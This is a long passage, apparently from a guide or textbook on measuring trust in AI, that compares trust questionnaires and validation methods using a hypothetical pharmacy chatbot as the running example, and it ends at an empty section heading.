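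The familiarity item can distort comparisons over time. A customer who answers 2 on first using the chatbot and 7 a year later raises their average by 0.42, even if they trust it no more than before. The item "provides security" is ambiguous, because some customers of a pharmacy will think of their medical data and others of their health.

The scale may also make systems look better than people think they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The skew matters most for claims like the pharmacy's, which treat a 6 as high in itself. It matters less when comparing two chatbots if it is the same for both, although scores crowded near the top make it hard to tell a good chatbot from a better one.

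### Can software be deceptive or benevolent?

A chatbot can deceive people without having a mind. If a pharmacy programs its chatbot to describe an expensive brand as safer than an identical generic, customers will form a false belief that the pharmacy wanted them to have. But a customer asked to rate the statement "the system is deceptive" may instead wonder whether a program can intend anything, and give a number anyway because the form requires one.

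In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people mark questions as not applicable instead of giving a rating. In their first study, 78 Americans read about a wheeled or otherwise non-humanoid robot guiding them through an office building. On the way to a meeting, it entered the wrong room and spun in circles. Later a fire alarm went off, and the robot beckoned them away from a glowing exit sign. Each person then rated the robot on one of four sets of questions. Besides the usual answers, they could choose "non-applicable to this robot" or "non-applicable to robots in general".

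Two of the sets were halves of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a list of adjectives for robots. People marked an average of 34.3% of the items about sincerity and ethics as not applicable to robots in general, against 6.7% of the items about capability and reliability. Nobody gave that answer for the other two questionnaires. Almost half of the people who saw "principled" said it didn't apply to robots in general, and 42.8% said the same of "truthful" and "benevolent". Other items seemed inapplicable only to this robot. For example, 38.1% said this about whether one could confide in it, which is reasonable because the robot didn't use language.

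The explanations people gave are more troubling than the refusals. Some people who thought robots cannot lie gave high ratings for honesty. One wrote, "I don't see how the robot can be disingenuous". Others thought honesty is a human quality and gave neutral or low ratings. People who agreed that the robot had no inner life could therefore give it opposite ratings. Still others rated the programmer instead of the robot.

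The second study had 126 participants, who answered all four sets of questions. Half read the evacuation story. The rest read about a humanoid robot that promised not to immobilise their spaceship in a computer game, immobilised it anyway, and then apologised for pushing the wrong button. Within each group, some people could mark items as not applicable and others had to rate every item.

| Sincerity and ethics items | Evacuation robot | Game robot |
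|---|---|---|
| Marked "not applicable to robots in general" | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| Marked "not applicable to this robot" | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Average score, with the option to decline | 4.03 | 3.20 |
| Average score, without the option | 4.03 | 3.43 |

The change in the first row is odd, because a story about one robot should not alter what is true of robots in general. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's ideas about robots are fragile and that people quickly apply human terms to robots in a social situation. The second robot looked human, spoke and broke a promise, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered. A chatbot that apologises for its mistakes is closer to the game robot, and customers may find questions about its honesty natural.

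Letting people decline items made no significant difference to the average scores. One reason is that people rarely declined items other than those about sincerity and ethics. People also chose "neither disagree nor agree" more often on items that many considered inapplicable. That answer counts as 4, which is close to the average for the evacuation robot. People who reinterpreted the words may also have given high and low ratings that cancelled out. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of half a point.

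A stable average can therefore hide answers that mean different things. If a customer gives the chatbot a 4 for integrity, the pharmacy can't tell whether the customer trusts it moderately or thinks the question is silly. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues advise against deleting such items, because people sometimes do judge machines in these terms, as they did with the game robot. They recommend adding both "not applicable" answers, plus a "not enough information" answer, and reporting how many people choose them. Aquilino and colleagues suggest choosing measures according to how humanlike a system is and where people use it.

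Another solution is to ask about the developers instead. The psychologist Moritz Körber's questionnaire on trust in automation, which the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces, includes "The developers are trustworthy" and a statement about whether they take the respondent's well-being seriously. Companies can have motives, so these questions avoid the puzzle of whether software can. But customers may not know who developed the chatbot.

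### Single questions and longer scales

Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, typically just one, such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" A single question like this is plainly about trust and is quick enough to repeat after every answer the chatbot gives. But respondents must each decide what trust means, and a low rating doesn't show why they gave it. Kohn and colleagues advise taking the question from an established scale and citing it, so that others can compare results. They note that single questions about mental workload can be as accurate as long questionnaires, but call for research on whether the same is true of trust.

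John Lee and Neville Moray asked operators how much they trusted an automatic controller and how confident they were in doing the job by hand. People tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. If the pharmacy asked the second question too, the answers could explain why a retired nurse trusts the chatbot but never consults it.

Longer scales differ in what they add to this basic question. The Trust Scale for Explainable AI, by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, has eight items, many of them borrowed from earlier scales, such as the Jian scale's item about wariness. It covers confidence, predictability and correctness, but also speed and whether the person likes using the system to make decisions. A chatbot could therefore score higher for being fast, even if customers were no more willing to act on its advice.

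The MDMT separates performance from morality, and its latest version, with 20 items, adds benevolence. Respondents can also decline items that don't fit. The HRI Scale Database's entry quotes the MDMT's definition of trust as a relation in which someone "accepts vulnerability" because of what they expect from another. But the questionnaire's items are adjectives describing the robot. Someone can call a robot capable and sincere without being willing to accept any vulnerability to it, so the MDMT is better evidence of perceived trustworthiness than of trust.

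Sample items from different questionnaires show how far apart their subjects are:

| What the item is about | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I can trust the system" | Jian scale |
| Willingness to be vulnerable | Wishing for a good way to monitor the robot's decisions (agreement means less trust) | Reliance Intention Scale, one of the questionnaires in Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' studies |
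| Perceived trustworthiness of the system | "The system works reliably" | Körber's questionnaire |
| Perceived trustworthiness of its makers | "The developers are trustworthy" | Körber's questionnaire |
| Intended use | "I would follow the system's recommendation" | The 2025 validation of the Jian scale |
| Experience | "I already know similar systems" | Körber's questionnaire |

A study should score people's intention to use a system separately from their trust in it. If a trust score includes the item "I would follow the system's recommendation", it will predict whether people intend to follow the recommendation because it already measures that intention. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* avoided this problem by measuring intentions with three separate items.

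### Scales for today's AI

Several groups have recently written new questionnaires because the older ones were about factory controllers and robots. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents one for lay people who use medical AI. It has 16 statements, two on each of eight subjects: understandability, technical competence, consistent performance, helpfulness, personal attachment, user autonomy, faith and the credibility of the institutions behind the system. Seven experts reviewed a pool of 40 statements, and nine lay people then explained the ones that were kept in their own words.

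Those interviews revealed problems that statistics might have missed. One statement was that the system used "appropriate methods", which people took to mean ethical methods, effective methods, methods that human professionals use, or even methods that take data without the user's permission. One interviewee found the word "a bit too fluid". In another statement, "suitable for my style" made people think of their lifestyle, including yoga, and "vendors" made someone think of food. Larasati and colleagues replaced "style" and "vendors" but kept "appropriate methods".

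Some of the final statements still combine two claims. One combines liking the system with feeling a sense of loss without it, so a customer who agrees with only half has no good answer. After the interviews, 300 online workers watched a two-minute video about a health app and then rated the statements. One statement was that the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times, which nobody can learn from a short video. The faith items include believing the AI over oneself when unsure of its result. Agreement indicates trust, but a pharmacy that wants customers to question doubtful advice should not be pleased by a high score.

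In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) started with 14 statements, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and surveyed 934 people. The final ten statements fall under three headings. Instrumental trust covers capability and stable performance. Relational trust includes whether AI tools "care about my well-being and health". Transparency-grounded trust consists of statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs".

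This last statement is about what would increase trust, so agreement doesn't show that someone trusts AI now. A sceptic might agree strongly, and someone who already trusts AI completely might disagree. Yet the overall score is the average of all three parts, each scored out of five. A person who scores 2, 2 and 5 gets a 3, as does a person who scores 4, 4 and 1, although the second seems far more trusting. When Lai and colleagues analysed the three parts together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

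Lai and colleagues chose this wording because interviewees tied their confidence to having sources they could check. That is a good reason to ask about transparency, but reporting the answers separately, as a demand for explanations, would be clearer.

The survey also bears on whether people distinguish honesty from competence in software. Answers to the two statements about integrity mostly varied together with answers about capability. The researchers dropped both integrity statements, so the finished scale no longer covers integrity. Respondents may have read "truthful" as "accurate". If so, Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and integrity is hard to measure in chatbots with such statements.

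### Reworded items and competing scales

Researchers often reword a questionnaire to fit the system they are studying. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues note that robot researchers change "the system has integrity" to "the robot has integrity" and replace "top management" with "the robot" in statements that Mayer and Davis wrote for employees. Some researchers also give the Jian scale five answer options instead of its original seven. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, warns that altering the components of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity.

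Some wording changes are necessary, since a customer can't say whether "top management" is good at spotting drug interactions. But a new noun can change what people judge, as the contrast between the evacuation and game robots suggests. Translation is a larger change, and Lai and colleagues' respondents read the statements in Chinese, so an English-speaking pharmacy would need to retest the English translations given in the paper.

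Keeping an item's original wording can also cause problems, because people may not understand it even if it comes from a respected scale. The item about "appropriate methods" that confused Larasati and colleagues' interviewees was already in Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire of 2000, and a later questionnaire applied it to GPS, according to the *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*.

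Researchers use so many different trust questionnaires that their results are hard to compare. *Measuring trust* (2023) collected 46 questionnaires with 626 items between them. Of these questionnaires, 27 were about trust in automation, and the rest were about trust in people and online shopping. The paper represented words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and used them to map which items and questionnaires resemble each other. The map helps researchers find alternatives, but people may still answer similarly worded items differently.

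Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, are more optimistic. They selected the most cited and best-validated questionnaires, matched up different names for the same factors, and combined results from studies of how those factors relate to each other. They conclude that researchers are converging on one model of trust in automation, and that the questionnaires measure different parts of it. If this is correct, researchers could translate many findings from one scale to another. That is harder with newer scales. Lai and colleagues list eight other measures for AI from 2025 and 2026, which cover topics ranging from competence to "emotional validation" and the suspension of critical judgement.

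Because there are so many scales, a company can also choose a flattering one. If customers like the chatbot's manner but doubt its answers, a scale with many items about warmth will give a higher score than one about accuracy, and the company can truthfully report either score as trust. Stating the purpose and naming the questionnaire before collecting responses makes this harder.

### A choice for one purpose

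Suppose the pharmacy wants to know why many customers who ask the chatbot about drug combinations then ring the pharmacist with the same question. They may doubt the chatbot's accuracy or suspect that the pharmacy uses it to sell more pills. They may also trust it and ring for some other reason. The questionnaire has to score these possibilities separately. It can have more than one question because customers will fill it in only once.

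The Jian scale is a poor fit because it is usually reported as a single score, which mixes these explanations. A single question would show how much customers trust the chatbot but not why. Lai and colleagues' scale is about generative AI in general. Larasati and colleagues' scale and TAIGHA, a scale for AI-generated health advice, are closer fits, but Larasati and colleagues' scale has no items about whose interests the system serves. The MDMT separates performance from morality, but customers would have to decide whether a chatbot can be benevolent.

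Körber's questionnaire suits this purpose best. It has separate sets of items on competence, the developers' intentions and trust itself, and Kohn and colleagues note that researchers can analyse each set independently. The pharmacy could use these three sets and leave out the one on familiarity. It would replace "the system" with "the chatbot" and "the developers" with "the pharmacy", since customers are wondering about the pharmacy's motives. It should report both wording changes, because the second changes whom customers are judging.

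It should also add one statement of its own about intended use, such as "I would take two medicines together on the chatbot's advice without ringing a pharmacist", and score it separately. Each statement needs a "not enough information" option. Before the survey, about ten customers should explain every statement in their own words, which would show whether they take "the pharmacy" to mean the company or the person behind the counter.

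If customers who phone give low scores for competence, the pharmacy should find out which answers they doubt and check whether those answers are wrong. If they give high scores for competence but low ones for the pharmacy's intentions, that would suggest they suspect a sales motive, which a more accurate chatbot would not change. If they give high scores on all three sets but reject the statement about taking the medicines, they may want a person to confirm the answer when a mistake could hurt them.

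## Testing whether the scores hold together

Before the pharmacy interprets its customers' answers, it should run checks to see whether they behave as a measure of trust would. A questionnaire can pass any one of these checks and still measure something other than trust.

The Jian scale is a useful example because researchers used it widely long before they tested it thoroughly. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found no test of its validity in the original paper. Scharowski and colleagues have since tested it on AI with 1,485 American adults, using four videos:

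- A good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant.
- A bad chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.
- A good self-driving car drove safely through a city.
- A bad self-driving car approached a crossing and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

Each participant watched videos of one good system and one bad system of a different type. After each video, they filled in the Jian scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system", and some other questionnaires.

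### Internal consistency

The usual first check is whether people who agree with one item also agree with the others. Researchers summarise this with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. If a questionnaire has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Alpha therefore rises when the items correlate more strongly or when the questionnaire gets longer. Scharowski and colleagues count anything above 0.80 as good. They found 0.94 for the seven favourable items and 0.88 for the five unfavourable ones.

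A high alpha doesn't show that all the items measure the same thing. Suppose six items are about the chatbot's accuracy and six are about the colours of the pharmacy's website. Answers within each set correlate at 0.7, and answers from different sets don't correlate at all. The average correlation over all 66 pairs of items is 0.32, but alpha is 0.85, so the questionnaire passes.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, Melanie McGrath and colleagues found alphas of 0.94 and 0.95 for all 12 items of the Jian scale together. They concluded that the items measure a similar construct and that the scale is suitable for measuring trust in AI. A high alpha is weak evidence for this, especially because the items fell into two groups in their own analysis.

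A low figure is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Risk Reduction* describes a national survey in China that used two items to measure whether people think automated technology is competent. One was favourable and the other was a reversed item about wariness, and answers to the two hardly correlated. Respondents may have misread the reversed item, or they may have thought the technology competent and reasonably been wary of it anyway.

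Consistency over time needs a separate check. As with Rotter's scale, scores from different times may disagree because trust has changed. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time and then repeatedly over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The pharmacy should therefore test stability on customers who already know the chatbot well, while nobody is updating it.

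### One factor or two

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain why answers to some items vary together. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check how closely the correlations implied by that grouping match those in the data.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension. Scharowski and colleagues compared that model with one that had separate factors for the favourable and unfavourable items.

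| Statistic | What it means | Pass mark | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | How badly the model misses the data, allowing for its complexity (0 is perfect) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| CFI | How much better the model does than one in which the items are unrelated (1 is perfect) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | The typical gap between predicted and actual correlations (0 is perfect) | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

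The one-factor model fails on all three statistics. The two-factor model fits clearly better but still misses the RMSEA cutoff by a wide margin. Only these two models were compared, so a third might fit better than either. McGrath and colleagues found much the same with 270 other people (RMSEA 0.09 and CFI 0.96 for two factors). In an earlier sample of theirs, the item "I am wary of the system" fit about equally well with both groups of items.

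Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 in Scharowski and colleagues' data. If they were perfect opposites, the correlation would be close to −1. Random error in people's answers weakens any correlation, but correcting for it with the two alphas only brings the figure to about −0.77. Pooling the videos strengthens the correlation, because good systems raised trust and lowered distrust. The published means and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

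### Two attitudes or two kinds of wording

These results are hard to interpret because all the trust items on the Jian scale are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable. The two factors could therefore come from the way people respond to unfavourable statements.

*Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) explains how reversed items can produce a second factor even if there is only one attitude. A researcher might add "The AI-system is unreliable" as a reversed version of "The AI-system is reliable". On a scale from 1 to 7, a 2 on the reversed item is scored as a 6, so the two scores should match. But some people agree with both statements, perhaps because they are hurrying or tend to agree with whatever they read. Their answers make the reversed items resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, so the analysis can group them as a separate factor.

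Walker and colleagues note that such factors have appeared in other fields too. *The Ephemeral Nature of Wording Effects* tries to identify the respondents who react to wording, and tests whether they change how many dimensions well-known questionnaires about self-esteem and optimism appear to have. There is also some direct evidence that trust and distrust are opposites. *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion* concludes that all three traits lie on one continuum. But that study was about people's general dispositions, and someone who is about as trusting as most people could still have separate reasons to trust and distrust a particular chatbot.

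Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think theory supports treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann associated distrust with strong negative emotions and trust with calmer ones, and Scharowski and colleagues' results seem to fit this. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust scores but only −0.17 with distrust scores. Negative mood correlated at −0.32 with trust scores and 0.46 with distrust scores. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations for each mood should be about equal in size.

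But a habit of ticking high numbers would also produce this pattern. People with the habit score higher on everything, including trust, distrust and both kinds of mood, which strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. In both pairs, the positive correlation is stronger.

Other surveys mix wording with content in the same way. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, 923 people responded to eight items about AI. Two of the items formed a factor that the researchers named distrust. They were the only unfavourable items, but also the only ones about intentional harm ("AI can intentionally do bad things"). A respondent who thinks software has no intentions would disagree with both, even if they didn't trust it.

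Researchers also have to choose names for the factors they find. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS) with nearly 3,000 people in China and the United States. Four of the Jian scale's five unfavourable items again formed a group, together with "It is risky to interact with AI". Sun and colleagues called this factor "perceived risk", although Scharowski and colleagues had called nearly the same items distrust.

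A better test would separate wording from content. The pharmacy could write favourable and unfavourable statements about expecting help ("The chatbot will catch dangerous combinations", "The chatbot will miss dangerous combinations") and about expecting harm ("The chatbot never pushes pills I don't need", "The chatbot pushes pills I don't need"). If answers group by whether the statements are about help or harm, there is a case for two attitudes, but if they group by whether the statements are favourable or unfavourable, the second factor is an artefact of the wording.

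### What a single score hides

Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any. This is good advice even if the second factor turns out to be an artefact, because readers can combine the two scores later but can't recover them from a single published average.

Suppose one customer gives 1 to all 7 trust items and all 5 distrust items. To get a single score, the pharmacy reverses the distrust items, turning each 1 into a 7. The average is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 3.5. Another customer averages 5 for trust and 6.6 for distrust. The reversed distrust score is 1.4, and the average is again (7 × 5 + 5 × 1.4) / 12 = 3.5.

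The pharmacy would record the same moderate trust for both, but the low scores may come from someone who has just opened the chatbot and has no opinion of it, while the high ones may come from a regular user who relies on its advice about antibiotics but suspects it of pushing vitamins. Scharowski and colleagues give a similar example of a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. They consider this combination of trust and distrust the best one.

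The customer who gave 1 to everything may simply not have read the questions. To guard against this, Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told participants which answer to tick, and excluded people who got these wrong. Without such a check, the pharmacy might mistake careless customers for undecided ones.

### Relations with other measures

Two further checks compare the questionnaire with other measures. Its scores should correlate with measures of the same or related attributes (convergent validity), but not too strongly with measures of different attributes (discriminant validity).

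Trust scores on the Jian scale correlated at 0.85 with scores on a questionnaire about trust in the situation shown in the video. Scharowski and colleagues expected a strong but imperfect relation and count this as a success. The result is good convergent evidence, but such a high correlation makes it less clear that the two questionnaires measure different kinds of trust.

McGrath and colleagues expected people who generally trust others to give AI higher ratings, but in most of their comparisons they found no significant relation. The ratings were more closely related to a general tendency to trust machines. In their first study, the two correlated at between 0.41 and 0.67 when the AI performed well, but not significantly when it performed badly. They suggest that people with all-or-nothing expectations of machines may react especially strongly to failure. They judge the results for machines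 consistent enough to support the scale.

By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, a failed prediction can mean that the test is bad, that the theory is wrong, or that the study couldn't detect the effect. Each of McGrath and colleagues' groups had about 45 people, too few to reliably detect correlations much below 0.4. Sun and colleagues used a different trust scale with 1,426 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between trust in AI and trust in strangers. So there may be a weak relation, but questionnaires about trusting people are of little use for validating a measure of trust in chatbots.

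Discriminant validity is especially important for a questionnaire with several parts. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults about a new chatbot, described as either American or Chinese. Participants rated their trust in it on 11 items about competence, benevolence and integrity, and then debated with it. The chatbot was GPT-4o in both cases.

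A three-factor model fitted these ratings about as well as one that merged benevolence with integrity (a CFI of 0.957 against 0.955). But its benevolence and integrity factors correlated at 0.966. People who rated the chatbot highly on one almost always rated it highly on the other, so the researchers dropped the three-factor model. Sun and colleagues also ended up with a single factor for the two qualities.

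*The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, a study of adolescents, reports an excellent fit for a model that treats competence, benevolence and integrity as three factors (RMSEA = 0.05, CFI = 0.99). But a three-factor model can fit well even when two of its factors are nearly identical, so researchers also need to check the correlations between factors.

The 0.966 figure doesn't prove that benevolence and integrity are the same. Participants had read only a paragraph about an unfamiliar chatbot, so they had little basis for judging the two separately. Customers who discover that the pharmacy's chatbot is kind to them but sells their data might well rate the two qualities differently.

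Liu and colleagues did find a useful distinction between the two factors they kept. The Chinese label lowered ratings of benevolence and integrity by about a quarter of a standard deviation but left ratings of competence unchanged. An average of all 11 items would have obscured this difference.

### Telling good systems from bad ones

If a questionnaire measures trust, scores should differ between systems that people have obvious reasons to trust and systems they have obvious reasons not to. Scharowski and colleagues' participants gave these average ratings:

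| Measure | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good car | Bad car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Positive mood (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Negative mood (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Risk (0 to 100) | 8.28 | 45.94 | 39.27 | 89.20 |

Whether the system was good or bad accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores, and whether it was a car or a chatbot accounted for less than 1%. The table also shows that trust scores don't simply record mood, since trust fell by about two standard deviations between the good and the bad chatbot, while positive mood fell by about a third of one.

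However, this test was very easy, and so was the one by McGrath and colleagues. Everyone knows that the sky isn't brown, and even the single question about risk distinguished the two videos. Passing such a test shows that a scale has some use, but not that it can detect subtle faults.

A subtle fault would be much harder to detect. By a rough calculation, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two standard deviations needs about half a dozen people in each group, while a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation requires nearly 1,600 in each. Customers' ratings of the pharmacy's chatbot and of a near-perfect one might differ by even less.

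Trust scores were also almost the same for the bad chatbot and the bad car, although participants considered the car far riskier. Once a system has plainly failed, its trust score apparently depends little on how much harm the failure could do.

Researchers would learn more by showing participants the errors of several chatbots that differ only in error rate and finding the smallest difference that reliably changes the ratings.

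### A three-item version

Twelve items are too many to ask after every conversation with a chatbot, so McGrath and colleagues made a shorter version. They looked for items that agreed best with the rest of the scale and correlated best with people's intentions to use the AI. Three stood out:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

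They tested the short version in two further studies with about 180 people each. Participants read about an AI assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, then filled in either the short or the full version. When the assistant's performance varied, scores differed by 2.1 standard deviations on the short version, compared with 1.6 on the full version. When its integrity varied, they differed by 1.9 on the short version and 1.8 on the full version.

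The short version therefore detects large differences at least as well as the longer one, and it is sensible for tracking trust over many conversations. Its alpha was 0.97, which for three items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.92, so the items are nearly redundant.

The drawback is that the measure is narrower, since none of the three items is about integrity. McGrath and colleagues note this, and point out that scores still fell when the assistant lacked integrity. But in that story the assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list, and the customer ended up paying more than necessary. Participants may have been responding to the bad deal rather than to the hidden sponsorship. Even if they objected to the sponsorship, a score that falls for either reason can't show which problem caused the drop.

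The short version also has no unfavourable items, so it can't separate distrust from a lack of trust or identify people who agree with everything. Its scores predict intentions very well (together with a few other variables, they accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation), but the researchers had selected the items partly because they predicted intentions. Participants also answered both sets of questions in one sitting about the same imaginary assistant, and their answers don't show what they would do with a real one.

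### Equivalence across groups

If the pharmacy's Spanish-speaking customers average 5.5 and its English-speaking customers 5.0, the first group may trust the chatbot more, or may simply use the numbers differently. Researchers call the property they need here measurement invariance and test it in steps:

- Configural invariance: the items form the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance: each item is equally strongly related to its factor in both groups, so that a given rise in trust raises the answers by the same amount.
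- Scalar invariance: people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

Only the last step justifies comparing the groups' averages. Suppose one of the six items sounds milder in Spanish, so Spanish speakers rate it a full point higher than English speakers who trust the chatbot equally. That alone makes the Spanish average 0.17 points higher, without any difference in trust. If three items have this problem, the gap is 0.5 points, as large as the one the pharmacy found.

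Sun and colleagues ran these tests on the HAITS with 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. The overall fit was good (RMSEA = 0.055, CFI = 0.956). The scale passed every step when they compared men and women, but across countries it passed only the first two steps and part of the third. Chinese and American respondents with the same level of trust answered some items differently, so the researchers had to let the model treat those items differently in each country.

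Researchers can therefore use the HAITS to test whether trust goes with frequent use in both countries, but they shouldn't compare the countries' raw averages. They can compare trust levels with a statistical model that allows for the items that work differently in the two countries, as long as enough of the other items work the same way.

Even if the scores passed the test, the two samples would still differ in other ways. Sun and colleagues' American respondents were on average ten years older than the Chinese ones, and the two groups came from different online panels. Any remaining difference in trust could be due to age or recruitment rather than nationality.

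### What arithmetic the numbers allow

The checks so far have treated ratings as ordinary numbers that one can add and average. In *The Level of Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Wei, Bolton and Humphrey (2020) take up the question of whether this is justified. The level of measurement determines which calculations make sense, and three levels matter here:

- On an ordinal scale, only the order means anything. The winner of a race beat the runner-up, but the positions don't show by how much.
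- On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but zero is arbitrary. Degrees Celsius are an example.
- On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so one can also say that something is twice as heavy or twice as long.

Trust ratings are not on a ratio scale, so it is meaningless to say that customers trust one chatbot two or three times as much as another. Suppose one chatbot gets a 2 and another a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The second rating is twice the first. But the pharmacy could just as well have numbered the same seven boxes from 0 to 6. The ratings would then be 1 and 3, and the second would be three times the first, even though customers' trust had not changed.

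It is less clear whether ratings reach the interval level. That would require the step from 5 to 6 to represent as much extra trust as the step from 2 to 3, and the numbers on a form don't guarantee this. If the steps are unequal, even comparing averages can give the wrong result. Suppose two customers both rate one chatbot 4, but rate another 1 and 6. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first chatbot ranks higher. But if the step from 5 to 6 represents three times as much trust as each of the lower steps, the 6 should count as 8. The second chatbot then ranks higher, with an average of 4.5.

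This danger is greatest when averages are close and opinions are divided. If, for every number above the lowest, a larger share of customers gave one chatbot that number or higher, its average will be higher however the steps are spaced. Scharowski and colleagues also compared their good and bad systems using a test that depends only on the order of the scores, and the result agreed with their main analysis. If two versions of its chatbot differ modestly, the pharmacy would do better to publish the percentage of customers who chose each number, because this requires no assumption about the size of the steps.

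## Choosing who does the rating

The pharmacy could send its questionnaire to customers, to pharmacists, or to paid online workers who have never used the chatbot. It has to ask customers if it wants to know whether they trust the chatbot. Most customers can't recognise a wrong answer, though, so the pharmacy needs people who can to judge whether the chatbot deserves that trust.

### Asking users about their own trust

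Customers are the right people to rate their own trust because the attitude is theirs and they will take the pills. But the pharmacy has to reach typical customers. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports on a survey of more than 13,000 patients, of whom 43.9% trusted AI to provide reliable health information. Of all patients, 48.5% were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 77.3% of the 211 who described themselves as AI experts. A poll that mainly attracts technology enthusiasts would therefore probably overstate the trust of an elderly customer with six prescriptions.

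The survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people who had experience of AI or were sceptical of traditional medical authority were particularly likely to see AI as a competent and legitimate source of advice. It also found that people judge such advice partly by whether it seems intuitively plausible. These findings are useful for understanding customers' attitudes, but they are a reason not to rely on customers to judge the chatbot, because correct advice can seem implausible. For example, few people would guess that grapefruit juice can be dangerous with some cholesterol drugs.

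### Three kinds of expertise

People who judge whether the chatbot deserves trust may need to know about three different things:

- The subject. A pharmacologist knows which drugs interact and how badly.
- AI. An engineer knows that a language model can invent a reference or change its answer when someone rewords the question.
- The task as people practise it. A pharmacist at the counter knows that customers confuse brand names and forget to mention herbal remedies.

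One kind of expertise doesn't guarantee the others. The patients who called themselves AI experts were more confident about AI in medicine, but a person can understand how a language model works without knowing whether its advice on blood thinners is correct.

A study of drug advice shows how much the choice of expert can matter. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions that clinicians had sent to a German hospital's drug information centre in 2023. Three doctors compared the centre's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now long out of date, without being told which was which. They reported factual errors in very different numbers of ChatGPT's answers:

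| Doctor | Answers with errors, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Resident in internal medicine and toxicology, 1 year's experience | 32 |
| Resident in internal medicine, 4 years' experience | 23 |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23 years' experience | 39 |

The specialist must have found errors in at least 16 answers that the resident with four years' experience passed. Seniority alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the least experienced doctor found more errors than that resident did. Training in toxicology may have helped, but with only one doctor at each level, temperament could also explain the difference. There was no answer key, so some of the reported errors may not be real.

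All three doctors nevertheless rated the centre's answers above ChatGPT's, so any one of them could have told the pharmacy which source was better. But the estimate of how often ChatGPT was wrong would have ranged from a third to more than half, depending on which doctor the pharmacy hired.

Even within one subject, it matters how well raters know the topic of the question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Experts first judged reports on questions in or near their field, then reports on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. Both the experts and an AI judge marked irrelevant paragraphs. Where they disagreed, the researchers showed the experts the AI's reasoning and asked them to reconsider.

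The experts stuck to their own view about equally often on questions they had written and questions they hadn't. But they switched to the AI's view more often on the questions they hadn't written, and tended to call the disagreement a matter of opinion on their own questions. They may have switched because they were wrong or because they were easier to persuade, and the study can't separate these explanations. Hwang and colleagues recommend using people with deep knowledge to check detailed content, and people with a more general knowledge of the field to predict how ordinary users would judge a report.

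Experts also test systems in ways that a customer wouldn't think of. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes researchers trying out a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One checked whether it could use the figures as well as the main text. Another noticed that an answer didn't account for two states being mutually exclusive. The pharmacy should therefore let its experts question the chatbot themselves as well as score finished answers.

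### What lay raters miss

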